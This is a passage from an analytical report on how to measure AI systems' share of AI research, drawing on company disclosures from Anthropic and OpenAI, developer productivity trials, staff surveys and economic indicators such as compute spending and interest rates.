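Prices are public and change often, so they can seem like a good substitute for missing data on compute. They also reflect the cost of running a model, which training efficiency leaves out. If that cost halves, a company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop, which could make acceleration self-sustaining even if the main loop were slightly too weak to do so alone. They think the second loop is weak at present because the agents in METR's test gained so little from extra spending.

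Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text, but the price per token can be misleading. If it falls to a tenth of what it was but a new reasoning model uses 20 times as many tokens, each task costs twice as much. The price per task avoids this problem. According to The Decoder, Anthropic advertises Opus 5 as scoring twice as high as Opus 4.8 on the Frontier-Bench test at a lower cost per task. But a company can also cut prices without reducing its costs by accepting a smaller profit, and competition may force it to.

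Cheaper chips also complicate these measures. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672 in 2024, a 74-fold reduction. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes roughly a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware, 3 to needing fewer calculations, and the remaining 2 or so to better use of the chips. On these rough figures, the price fell about 2.4-fold a year, while the number of calculations fell only 1.25-fold a year.

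## Records from inside AI companies

Benchmark scores and prices reach outsiders late, but AI companies can observe their own research every day. They know which code an agent wrote, how long the agent ran and how often a person had to step in. CSET warns that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic and OpenAI both released much more than usual in September 2026, although each company decided what to measure and did the measuring itself.

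### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does and how independently. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The table is based on Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, with the AL3 share calculated by subtraction.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of the work, August 2026 |
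|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Identifies a problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved | None in any area measured |
| AL4 ("leads") | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Anything from no involvement (AL0) to a smaller role than AL3 | Less than 10% |

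In February, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at AL4. The company sampled the work from Slack and other internal records, and Claude models did most of the rating. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky and that the industry has no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Steady improvement can produce a rise that looks explosive, such as the one from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. Suppose the ease of handing over different pieces of work follows a bell curve, and better models shift the whole curve by the same distance every six months. If 1 per cent of the work is above the AL4 boundary in February and 26 per cent in August, 85 per cent will be above it by the next February. The share in the previous August would have been about 0.003 per cent. It would stay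 near zero, rise quickly and then level off, even though the models improved at the same pace throughout.

Small changes in rating could also shift the AL4 share substantially. Nearly two thirds of the work is at AL3, which differs from AL4 mainly in how closely a person directs the AI. If the raters became slightly more generous and moved one in ten AL3 tasks up a level, the AL4 share would rise by more than six percentage points. A new version of Claude might well rate the same work differently. Anthropic could check for this by having a single model rate old and new records together, and by having people rate some of them without knowing the dates. More generous rating is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the raters would have to move more than a quarter of the tasks that belong at AL3 up to AL4.

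Sampling from written records may also overstate AI's role. Agents log everything they do, but two researchers who decide over lunch to abandon a project may leave only one line on Slack. The index is good evidence that Anthropic's staff now give AI whole tasks instead of parts of tasks, but much weaker evidence about who makes the most important decisions.

### How much code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a share of generated code can include suggestions that finish a line an engineer has started, while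 Anthropic's agents sometimes write entire files.

These shares become less informative as they approach 100 per cent. At 80 per cent, AI writes four lines for every human line, and at 90 per cent it writes nine. If people kept writing the same amount, AI's output would have more than doubled while its share rose by only ten points.

The volume of code has no such ceiling. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for a researcher's total output, though some of his colleagues dispute his analysis. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day coding and half on other work, such as planning and reading results, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that other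 work. If AI made coding instant, the engineer could spend all day on the other work and would produce only twice as much code as before. For output to rise eightfold, either AI must also have sped up the other work, or much of the new code must need less of it than the old code did.

AI systems do some work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the service through which customers' software uses Claude) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have assigned an engineer to the job for that long, so the estimate doesn't mean it gained four years of research.

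The eightfold rise is also hard to interpret because human review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The figure counts code after review, so people must be spending less time on each line or leaving more of the checking to AI. Anthropic's automated reviewer checks every proposed change. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If engineers skim the code to keep up, the volume will rise immediately, but the mistakes may appear only weeks later, as failed training runs.

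### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays", each eight hours of running time, for every day of human work. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

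eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time can be a poor guide to output. An agent that watches a training run around the clock adds three agent-workdays a day, even if nothing goes wrong, and monitoring runs is one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. OpenAI also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

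Anthropic instead reports the number of agents working at any one time. In August, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform. If they all ran day and night, they would put in 90,000 agent-workdays every day, or 30 per person for a hypothetical staff of 3,000. That would be about ten times OpenAI's ratio, but the comparison would mean very little because Anthropic's count includes engineering that may have nothing to do with research, and an agent waiting for an experiment to finish may count as much as one writing code.

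Success rates on real tasks are closer to what an observer wants to know. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks whose outcome it could establish, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. Over half of the successes on tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed human help, but this count does not distinguish a small correction from an idea that rescued the project.

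Naam reads the same data as showing that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time stayed near 15 minutes even as success rates rose. Agents that go from completing 50 per cent of one-hour tasks to 70 per cent are more useful but still fall short of 80 per cent. Researchers who check the results can benefit from such agents long before they can leave them unsupervised. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that research could continue without people.

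Anthropic reported faster improvement on its most open-ended coding tasks, where Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude needed no corrections, whereas OpenAI's successes include tasks in which people stepped in. Staff at both companies choose what to delegate. Success rates will understate progress if people give agents harder jobs as the models improve, but they can rise even if the models don't improve, because people may learn which jobs to avoid giving them.

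OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. All the categories grew, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' text. That fits the company's account that people still set the priorities. However, the amount of text is an awkward measure of planning, because a decision about what to study next may take one sentence even if the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

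Researchers at OpenAI have been posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over those requests. Several teams that hold office hours for people with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. This suggests that agents have eased a real bottleneck. The drop in requests may be the most persuasive of OpenAI's records, even though the company never designed it as a measure of AI, because it doesn't depend on one AI rating another.

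OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute supply grew significantly over the same period, so agents may account for only part of the increase. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its usage figures.

### Disclosures since October

Anthropic's later disclosures are more about the pace of progress than the share of work. Mowshowitz notes that its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Because 1.5 was a minimum, the later estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 do not necessarily mean that progress accelerated further in the autumn.

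METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. To its credit, Anthropic had invited the evaluators in. But for more than two months, anyone relying on the public report would have underestimated the acceleration.

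Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold, and days later it announced that it had. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the pace Anthropic observes or expects has to be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. A company can therefore cross the threshold by changing its forecast, without any new measurement.

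Rapid progress attracts investors to Anthropic, but it also brings the company closer to its own safety thresholds and invites regulation. The company therefore has incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress, which makes it hard to guess whether a self-reported figure is more likely to be too high or too low.

Other claims include no measure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". He gave no definition or number, so readers cannot compare his remark with Anthropic's index or check in a year whether the signs have become stronger.

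### Records that would reveal more

AI's share of the technical advances a company adopts would be a more useful measure than its share of code. A company could list every change that made it into the training of its latest model, record whether AI or a person proposed each one, and weight the changes by the compute they saved. If AI proposed 12 changes that each cut training compute by 1 per cent, and people proposed 8 that each cut it by 10 per cent, AI would have originated 60 per cent of the advances but only about an eighth of the gain. METR has concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which suggests that the weighted and unweighted shares would differ widely at Anthropic today.

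Credit would be hard to assign when an idea comes out of a conversation between a researcher and Claude. Companies could add a third category for joint ideas, and even rough figures would be informative if that category shrank while the share credited to AI alone grew.

A second useful record is the time between model generations. For the feedback loop, this should be measured from when one model starts to help with research to when a successor built with its help does the same. The dates when training runs end don't show this interval, because a company running several projects side by side can finish a model every month even if each takes half a year. The training runs for Anthropic's three unreleased models, for example, ended roughly a month or two apart, in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express. Companies would have to publish the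 dates when models start to help with research, because outsiders usually see only the releases.

AI companies would have to mark deliberate delays in these records. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Anyone who saw only the longer gap between models might conclude that research had hit a bottleneck.

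Internal use of compute could give the earliest signal of the three. Chips are scarce, so managers who move them from human-led experiments to AI agents expect the agents to use them better. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold, which shows how quickly such a shift can begin. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) proposes a related measure, the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of labour. That share could also rise because people are running larger experiments, so it would help to know whether people or AI agents are leading the experiments.

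Anthropic's figures give a rough upper limit on the share of its AI research compute that goes to AI-driven research. In one week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute for all AI research and about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research. If the second pool is part of the first, AI-driven research used at most about half of the total, because otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6 per cent of the total. The true share could be far lower, and Anthropic should be able to calculate it from the same records.

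Compute records can also show a change of direction within days, whereas a capability index might take a year. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. A fall in one category is not necessarily a slowdown, since most of the compute in this case moved to other research.

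Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of work on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Restrictions like this could help measure how much a better model adds to research, which is the weakest part of the growth models. Researchers gain access to the stronger model on a known date, so the company could compare their results just before and just after. The comparison would be imperfect, because people might save difficult tasks for the new model. Anthropic could run a proper experiment with very little extra effort by giving different teams access on randomly chosen dates.

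## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up research

A company's records show what its researchers do with AI, but not how much they would have done without it. Experiments and surveys provide estimates of the difference AI makes. Their results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a fourfold speed-up, partly because they measure different things. AI can speed up a single task, a person's whole job or an entire research programme, and the gain usually shrinks as the scope widens.

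### From a task to a programme

If AI makes half of a researcher's work 10 times as fast, a 10-hour job still takes 5.5 hours, because the half that AI doesn't speed up takes 5. The whole job is then only 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up 80 per cent of the work by the same amount, the job is 3.6 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job if that share goes 2× as fast | 10× as fast | Infinitely fast |
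|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 20× |

These figures hold only if people keep doing the same mix of work, but they tend to do more of whatever AI has made faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. If AI halves the time for a pull request, the same work takes six hours, a speed-up of 33 per cent. But the engineer may use the spare two hours to write four more pull requests. That day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 50 per cent. The gain in value lies somewhere between the two.

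As AI gets better, the gap widens between the speed-up on people's old mix of work and the speed-up on their new mix. In METR's example, when AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the speed-up is 67 per cent on the old mix and 200 per cent on the new one, while value rises by 124 per cent. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people take on only because AI has made them quick. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a working week can truthfully report a 40-fold speed-up, even if the project is barely further along.

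A research programme also needs compute, which AI assistance doesn't supply. Thomas Kwa (2026) uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which a programme's speed is researchers' productivity to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the programme's speed. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was well short of doubling its pace of progress, although its research staff thought AI had made them about four times as productive. The formula helps to explain this gap, but a true fourfold gain would still have slightly more than doubled the pace, so either the staff were too optimistic or researchers' productivity affects speed less than the formula implies.

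### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known experiment ran from February to June 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on real issues in their own projects. It paid them $150 an hour and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI (METR 2026). Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

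Because every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill could not explain the result. But the trial covered only a few people, working on code they already knew well, with tools that developers soon replaced. By contrast, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found gains from an earlier, simpler assistant that suggests code as developers type. They combined three company experiments covering 4,867 developers, a random subset of whom got the assistant. Those who used it completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and less experienced developers gained most. The slowdown was therefore not a general finding about programming with AI. The slowdown trial's more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between how AI affected the developers' speed and how they believed it had.

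METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

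The trial had become hard to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 per cent told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

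Some of this selection also affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. A reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), raises the estimated overall speed-up from about 6 to about 20 per cent, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. No reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted.

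The refusals are some evidence that AI had become very useful, but they are not proof, because the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping. The design also has a weakness as a warning sign, because the more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will accept a random chance of having to work without it.

### Following developers at work

Researchers can avoid the refusals by observing people who choose when to use AI, but they lose the benefit of random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

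Their main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46 times. It compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removes changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two stricter methods compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. They give gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, but neither is statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, which is plausible because the gain rose steadily over the first nine months. Still, even this very detailed dataset is compatible with anything from a modest gain to a doubling.

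The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. But reviewers had about twice as much to check, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. AI adoption raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The smaller gain in older projects fits METR's first trial, in which people worked on code they had maintained for years.

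He and colleagues also tried to measure how much each new Claude model added to output, but 28 months of records were not enough to show it. Three important releases fell within that period, but when they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Output was already climbing as people used AI more, and they could not statistically separate that climb from the effect of better models. This is the study's most important negative result for an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop depends on how much a better model adds.

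*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

| Output | Compared with no AI |
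|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3× |

A 180 per cent rise in coding activity led to only 30 per cent more finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as review. They estimate that AI output substitutes so poorly for human effort that even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months.

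The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output, since each release may now contain more than it used to, and public software projects are not AI laboratories. But AI research goes through similar stages, in which code is used to run an experiment and the result then has to hold up in a larger test, so growth in the amount of code is poor evidence of how much faster research is producing such results.

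Kwa uses Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to reach a higher estimate for the company. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that productivity rose by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. He settles on roughly 2.5. His model is consistent with bottlenecks as strong as the ones on GitHub only if AI made coding more than 100 times as fast. The two measures of bottlenecks aren't identical, but a simpler explanation is that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a value in the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2.

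### What researchers report about themselves

Most of the evidence on AI researchers comes from surveys. The fourfold gain used in the growth-model estimate is the median answer from a poll that Anthropic ran in March 2026 among 130 people on its research teams. They compared their output with Claude Mythos Preview to their output with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. However, Anthropic acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and it expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower.

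The meaning of "four times" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out a literal reading, in which Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but each worked four hours for every hour they work now. A gain of that size would "radically shorten" the writer's timelines for advanced AI. This reading is much stronger than the claim that some of the work goes four times as fast, and respondents may have meant either.

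METR (2026) tested how much question wording affects answers by surveying 349 technical workers from February to April. When asked about speed, the median respondent reported a threefold gain. Three questions about the value of their work produced medians between 1.4x and 2x. Two of the value questions were roughly inverses of each other, so their answers should have nearly matched, but they didn't.

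Other details suggest that people overestimate their gains from AI. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also reported a 1.3-fold gain in value from AI for March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among a different group of people. The sample was not representative, as only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

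If people always exaggerated by the same factor, a rise in their answers would still be informative. Respondents who reported a 1.3-fold gain for 2025 reported a twofold gain for March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain for 2027. But they gave all three answers at once, so the rise may reflect their belief that AI is improving quickly. METR hopes to question the same people again, which would be a better test.

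In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6 to support an important safety claim, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk". It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's surveys on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

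METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of any public reports of automated research. Anthropic later polled a much larger sample of 130 people, but increasing the sample size cannot correct a mistake that most respondents share.

METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they prioritise answers from managers or specialists in productivity research over those from individual staff. The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because the benefit of the tools goes mainly to employers. It proposes repeating the question with employers, and with a real chance that respondents lose access for the month.

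### A trial that would measure the feedback

Even a perfect measurement of how much AI helps today would not show whether each better model adds enough to keep AI progress accelerating. METR's trials compared working with AI to working without it. Comparing the newest model with the previous one would be more useful, and recruiting would be easier because nobody would have to work without AI.

The most informative experiment would take place inside an AI company. Managers would pair teams similar in size, seniority and research area, then randomly give one team in each pair the newest model. They should assign whole teams rather than individuals because colleagues share code and ideas. The teams would work on their real projects for several months, with half the pairs getting only half their usual compute. If the new model raised output by 40 per cent in pairs with normal compute but by only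 5 per cent in the others, a lack of compute for experiments would be limiting how much AI could help.

The company should count as output only improvements that hold up in a larger training run, as judged by people who don't know which team produced them. It should also ask each team how much it thought the model had helped, to learn how far to trust its staff surveys, which are much easier to repeat.

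The trial could be fairly small if it looked for a large effect. If luck alone typically makes matched teams differ from the average by a factor of 1.5, the trial would need about 75 teams on each side for a good chance of detecting a 20 per cent gain, but only about seven to detect a doubling. The growth models' rough calibration implies that a new model 4.5 index points ahead of the old one would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. Seven teams a side could show whether the new model had a large effect, but distinguishing a doubling from a 50 per cent gain would take about 30 a side.

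The main obstacle to randomised trials is the burden of running them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) lists staff surveys among the easiest measures for companies to adopt and says that randomised trials need significantly more effort. A company in a race will be reluctant to withhold its best model from half of its teams. METR is considering designs that are easier to run, such as short, intensive experiments at higher pay, or fixed tasks that everyone attempts. These would reduce refusals, but a short trial cannot show whether AI helps people choose better projects, because a bad choice may take months to become obvious. The company would also have to repeat the trial with each major model, since a result from one pair of models may not hold for the next.

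## Economic and industry data

Outsiders can read an AI company's accounts, job adverts and price lists, and follow the wider economy through official statistics, even though they cannot run trials inside the company or read its internal messages. If AI took over much of AI research, the companies' mix of spending and staff should change first. Revenue and construction would probably change next, and national productivity last.

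### The compute share of research spending

When a company replaces a researcher with AI agents, it pays for chips instead of a salary. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, therefore proposes tracking compute's share of total AI research spending. The table shows how this share would change at a hypothetical company.

| What happens | Salaries | Compute | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
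| Starting point | $1.0bn | $2.0bn | 67% |
| AI replaces half the staff, using $0.2bn of extra compute | $0.5bn | $2.2bn | 81% |
| Chip prices double and the company buys as many as before | $1.0bn | $4.0bn | 80% |
| Chip prices halve and the company buys three times as many | $1.0bn | $3.0bn | 75% |
| Chip prices halve and the company buys as many as before | $1.0bn | $1.0bn | 50% |

Automation and a chip shortage both raise the share of an AI company's spending that goes to compute, and to almost the same level. Bigger training runs also raise it, while cheaper chips can raise or lower it, depending on how many more the company buys. To identify the cause, observers would need to know chip prices and how much of the company's compute runs AI agents.

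A breakdown of AI companies' research spending by input could help measure the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. If running AI agents takes 10 per cent of the budget, using 10 per cent more of them should add about 1 per cent to research effort. Managers may misjudge what agents are worth, but the share would still reflect what they believe. Analysts have used public filings to estimate several companies' spending on research compute, but not yet how that spending changes over time.

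A company could also replace all its researchers and still depend on people in chip factories and power stations. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a broader measure that counts human labour anywhere in the supply chain. It would show how close AI development is to sustaining itself without people, but it would be much harder to calculate.

### Hiring, internal compute and releases

The number of researchers may fall only very late in the automation of AI research. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes people more productive at whatever it cannot yet do. Companies may therefore keep hiring while AI takes over most of the tasks. Pay could become more unequal if some researchers gain far more from AI than others, but a bidding war for famous scientists would have the same effect. A company that stopped hiring, paid more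 for people who choose experiments well, and kept improving its models at the old pace would be stronger evidence of automation.

The compute a company keeps for its own agents is a more direct sign, especially when compared with the compute it uses to serve customers. If both grow equally fast, the company may simply be getting bigger. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement, reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. Internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold over the same period. The gap may arise because the figures cover different groups of staff or because newer models need more compute per token, but outsiders cannot tell which. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress on its own.

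Companies can also lose sales by using chips internally. OpenAI describes demand for models as growing faster than computing capacity, so a chip that runs an internal agent often cannot serve a paying customer. If a company tightened customers' usage limits while its stock of chips grew, it might be giving up sales to do more research, but a surge in demand could also explain the tighter limits.

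Release dates are easy to track, but short gaps between models may only mean that a company is developing several side by side. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions and says each can advance at its own pace. Withholding a model is also an ambiguous sign, because the company may want to keep a research advantage, or the model may be unsafe or too expensive to offer widely.

### Revenue, chips and power

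Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, and Anthropic's much faster. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Ordinary demand can explain both trends, because customers are buying more AI and investors are paying for chips because they expect sales to keep growing.

Comparing revenue growth with growth in the number of chips is more useful. If revenue triples while the number of chips grows 3.3-fold, revenue per chip falls by about 9 per cent. A burst of AI-driven research should raise revenue per chip unless competition cuts prices just as quickly, because more efficient models let a company serve more customers with the same chips. The published figures are too rough for this test, since one covers a few companies and the other the whole world, but it could be done with a single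 company's accounts.

Capital spending mostly reflects expectations, because companies commit to buildings and power supplies long before they use them. They would build the same data centre for automated researchers as for ordinary customers, and its power supply shows only how many chips it could run. Construction can also slow for reasons unrelated to AI research. At least 20 American data-centre projects collapsed in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. An explosion driven by software would need no new chips, so it could happen while capital spending stayed flat.

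### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist Nordhaus (2017) looked in US economic data for signs of a singularity, a point after which improvements in information technology make economic growth keep accelerating. Rapid progress in computing isn't enough to cause one, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Whether one occurs depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change.

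When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, producers switch so heavily to whichever input is getting cheaper that its share of income rises. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on an early version of the paper, describes a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, in which capital becomes 10 per cent more effective each year. In a simplified example with the same elasticity and rate of improvement, the quantities of capital and labour are fixed and capital starts with 30 per cent of income. Growth rises from about 3 per cent a year to 4.6 per cent after 35 years and 7.6 per cent after a century, although innovation never speeds up. With an elasticity of 0.8, growth falls to 1.5 per cent after 35 years because labour holds the economy back.

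This kind of singularity would give decades of warning, as productivity growth accelerated and capital's share of income climbed towards 100 per cent. Productivity growth was slowing, according to the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, and the blog post counts four of Nordhaus's six predictions as having the wrong sign. Nordhaus also compared prices and spending across 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012. Spending tended to shift towards goods whose prices were rising, so falling computer prices would not by themselves make computing dominate the economy.

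Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which a forum post interprets as not before 2100. He published the final version of his paper in 2021, before the current AI boom. His results are good evidence that computers had not been gradually pushing the economy towards explosive growth. They are much weaker evidence about AI research automation, which would change the rate of innovation that his simulation holds constant.

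### How little automation might be enough

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI helps to improve software, chips and other technology, and the extra output pays for more research and computing. In the model, whether growth explodes depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder, and the share of tasks AI has automated in each sector.

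*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13 per cent of tasks automated, assuming the same share in every sector. At 8 per cent, the long-run growth rate has only doubled. An observer relying on growth figures would therefore see a strong boom when the economy was more than halfway to the threshold. Actual growth would also take time to reach its new long-run rate, so even the boom might not yet be visible.

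Chip design is worth watching closely because, in the same model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring explosive growth closer as automating one in the production of final goods. In one simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

These results assume that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. If some essential tasks still need people, each additional AI worker contributes less, and growth slows unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. Even above the threshold, an explosion could take many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough. The 13 per cent figure is therefore a poor threshold for raising an alarm. Davidson and colleagues call the share of automated tasks observable, but Anthropic had to rely largely on Claude's ratings to estimate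 it for a single company.

### What interest rates could reveal

Financial markets might react before any of this happens. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. They consider AI that causes either explosive growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation:

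real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1 and people were certain that growth would be 30 per cent a year instead of 2, interest rates would be 28 percentage points higher.

Investors' uncertainty about the transformation makes bond yields a much weaker signal. In the extreme case, money is worthless to a bondholder afterward. A probability *p* that the transformation happens before a bond matures then lowers the bond's price by a fraction *p*, which raises the annual yield on a T-year bond by −ln(1 − *p*)/T.

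| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
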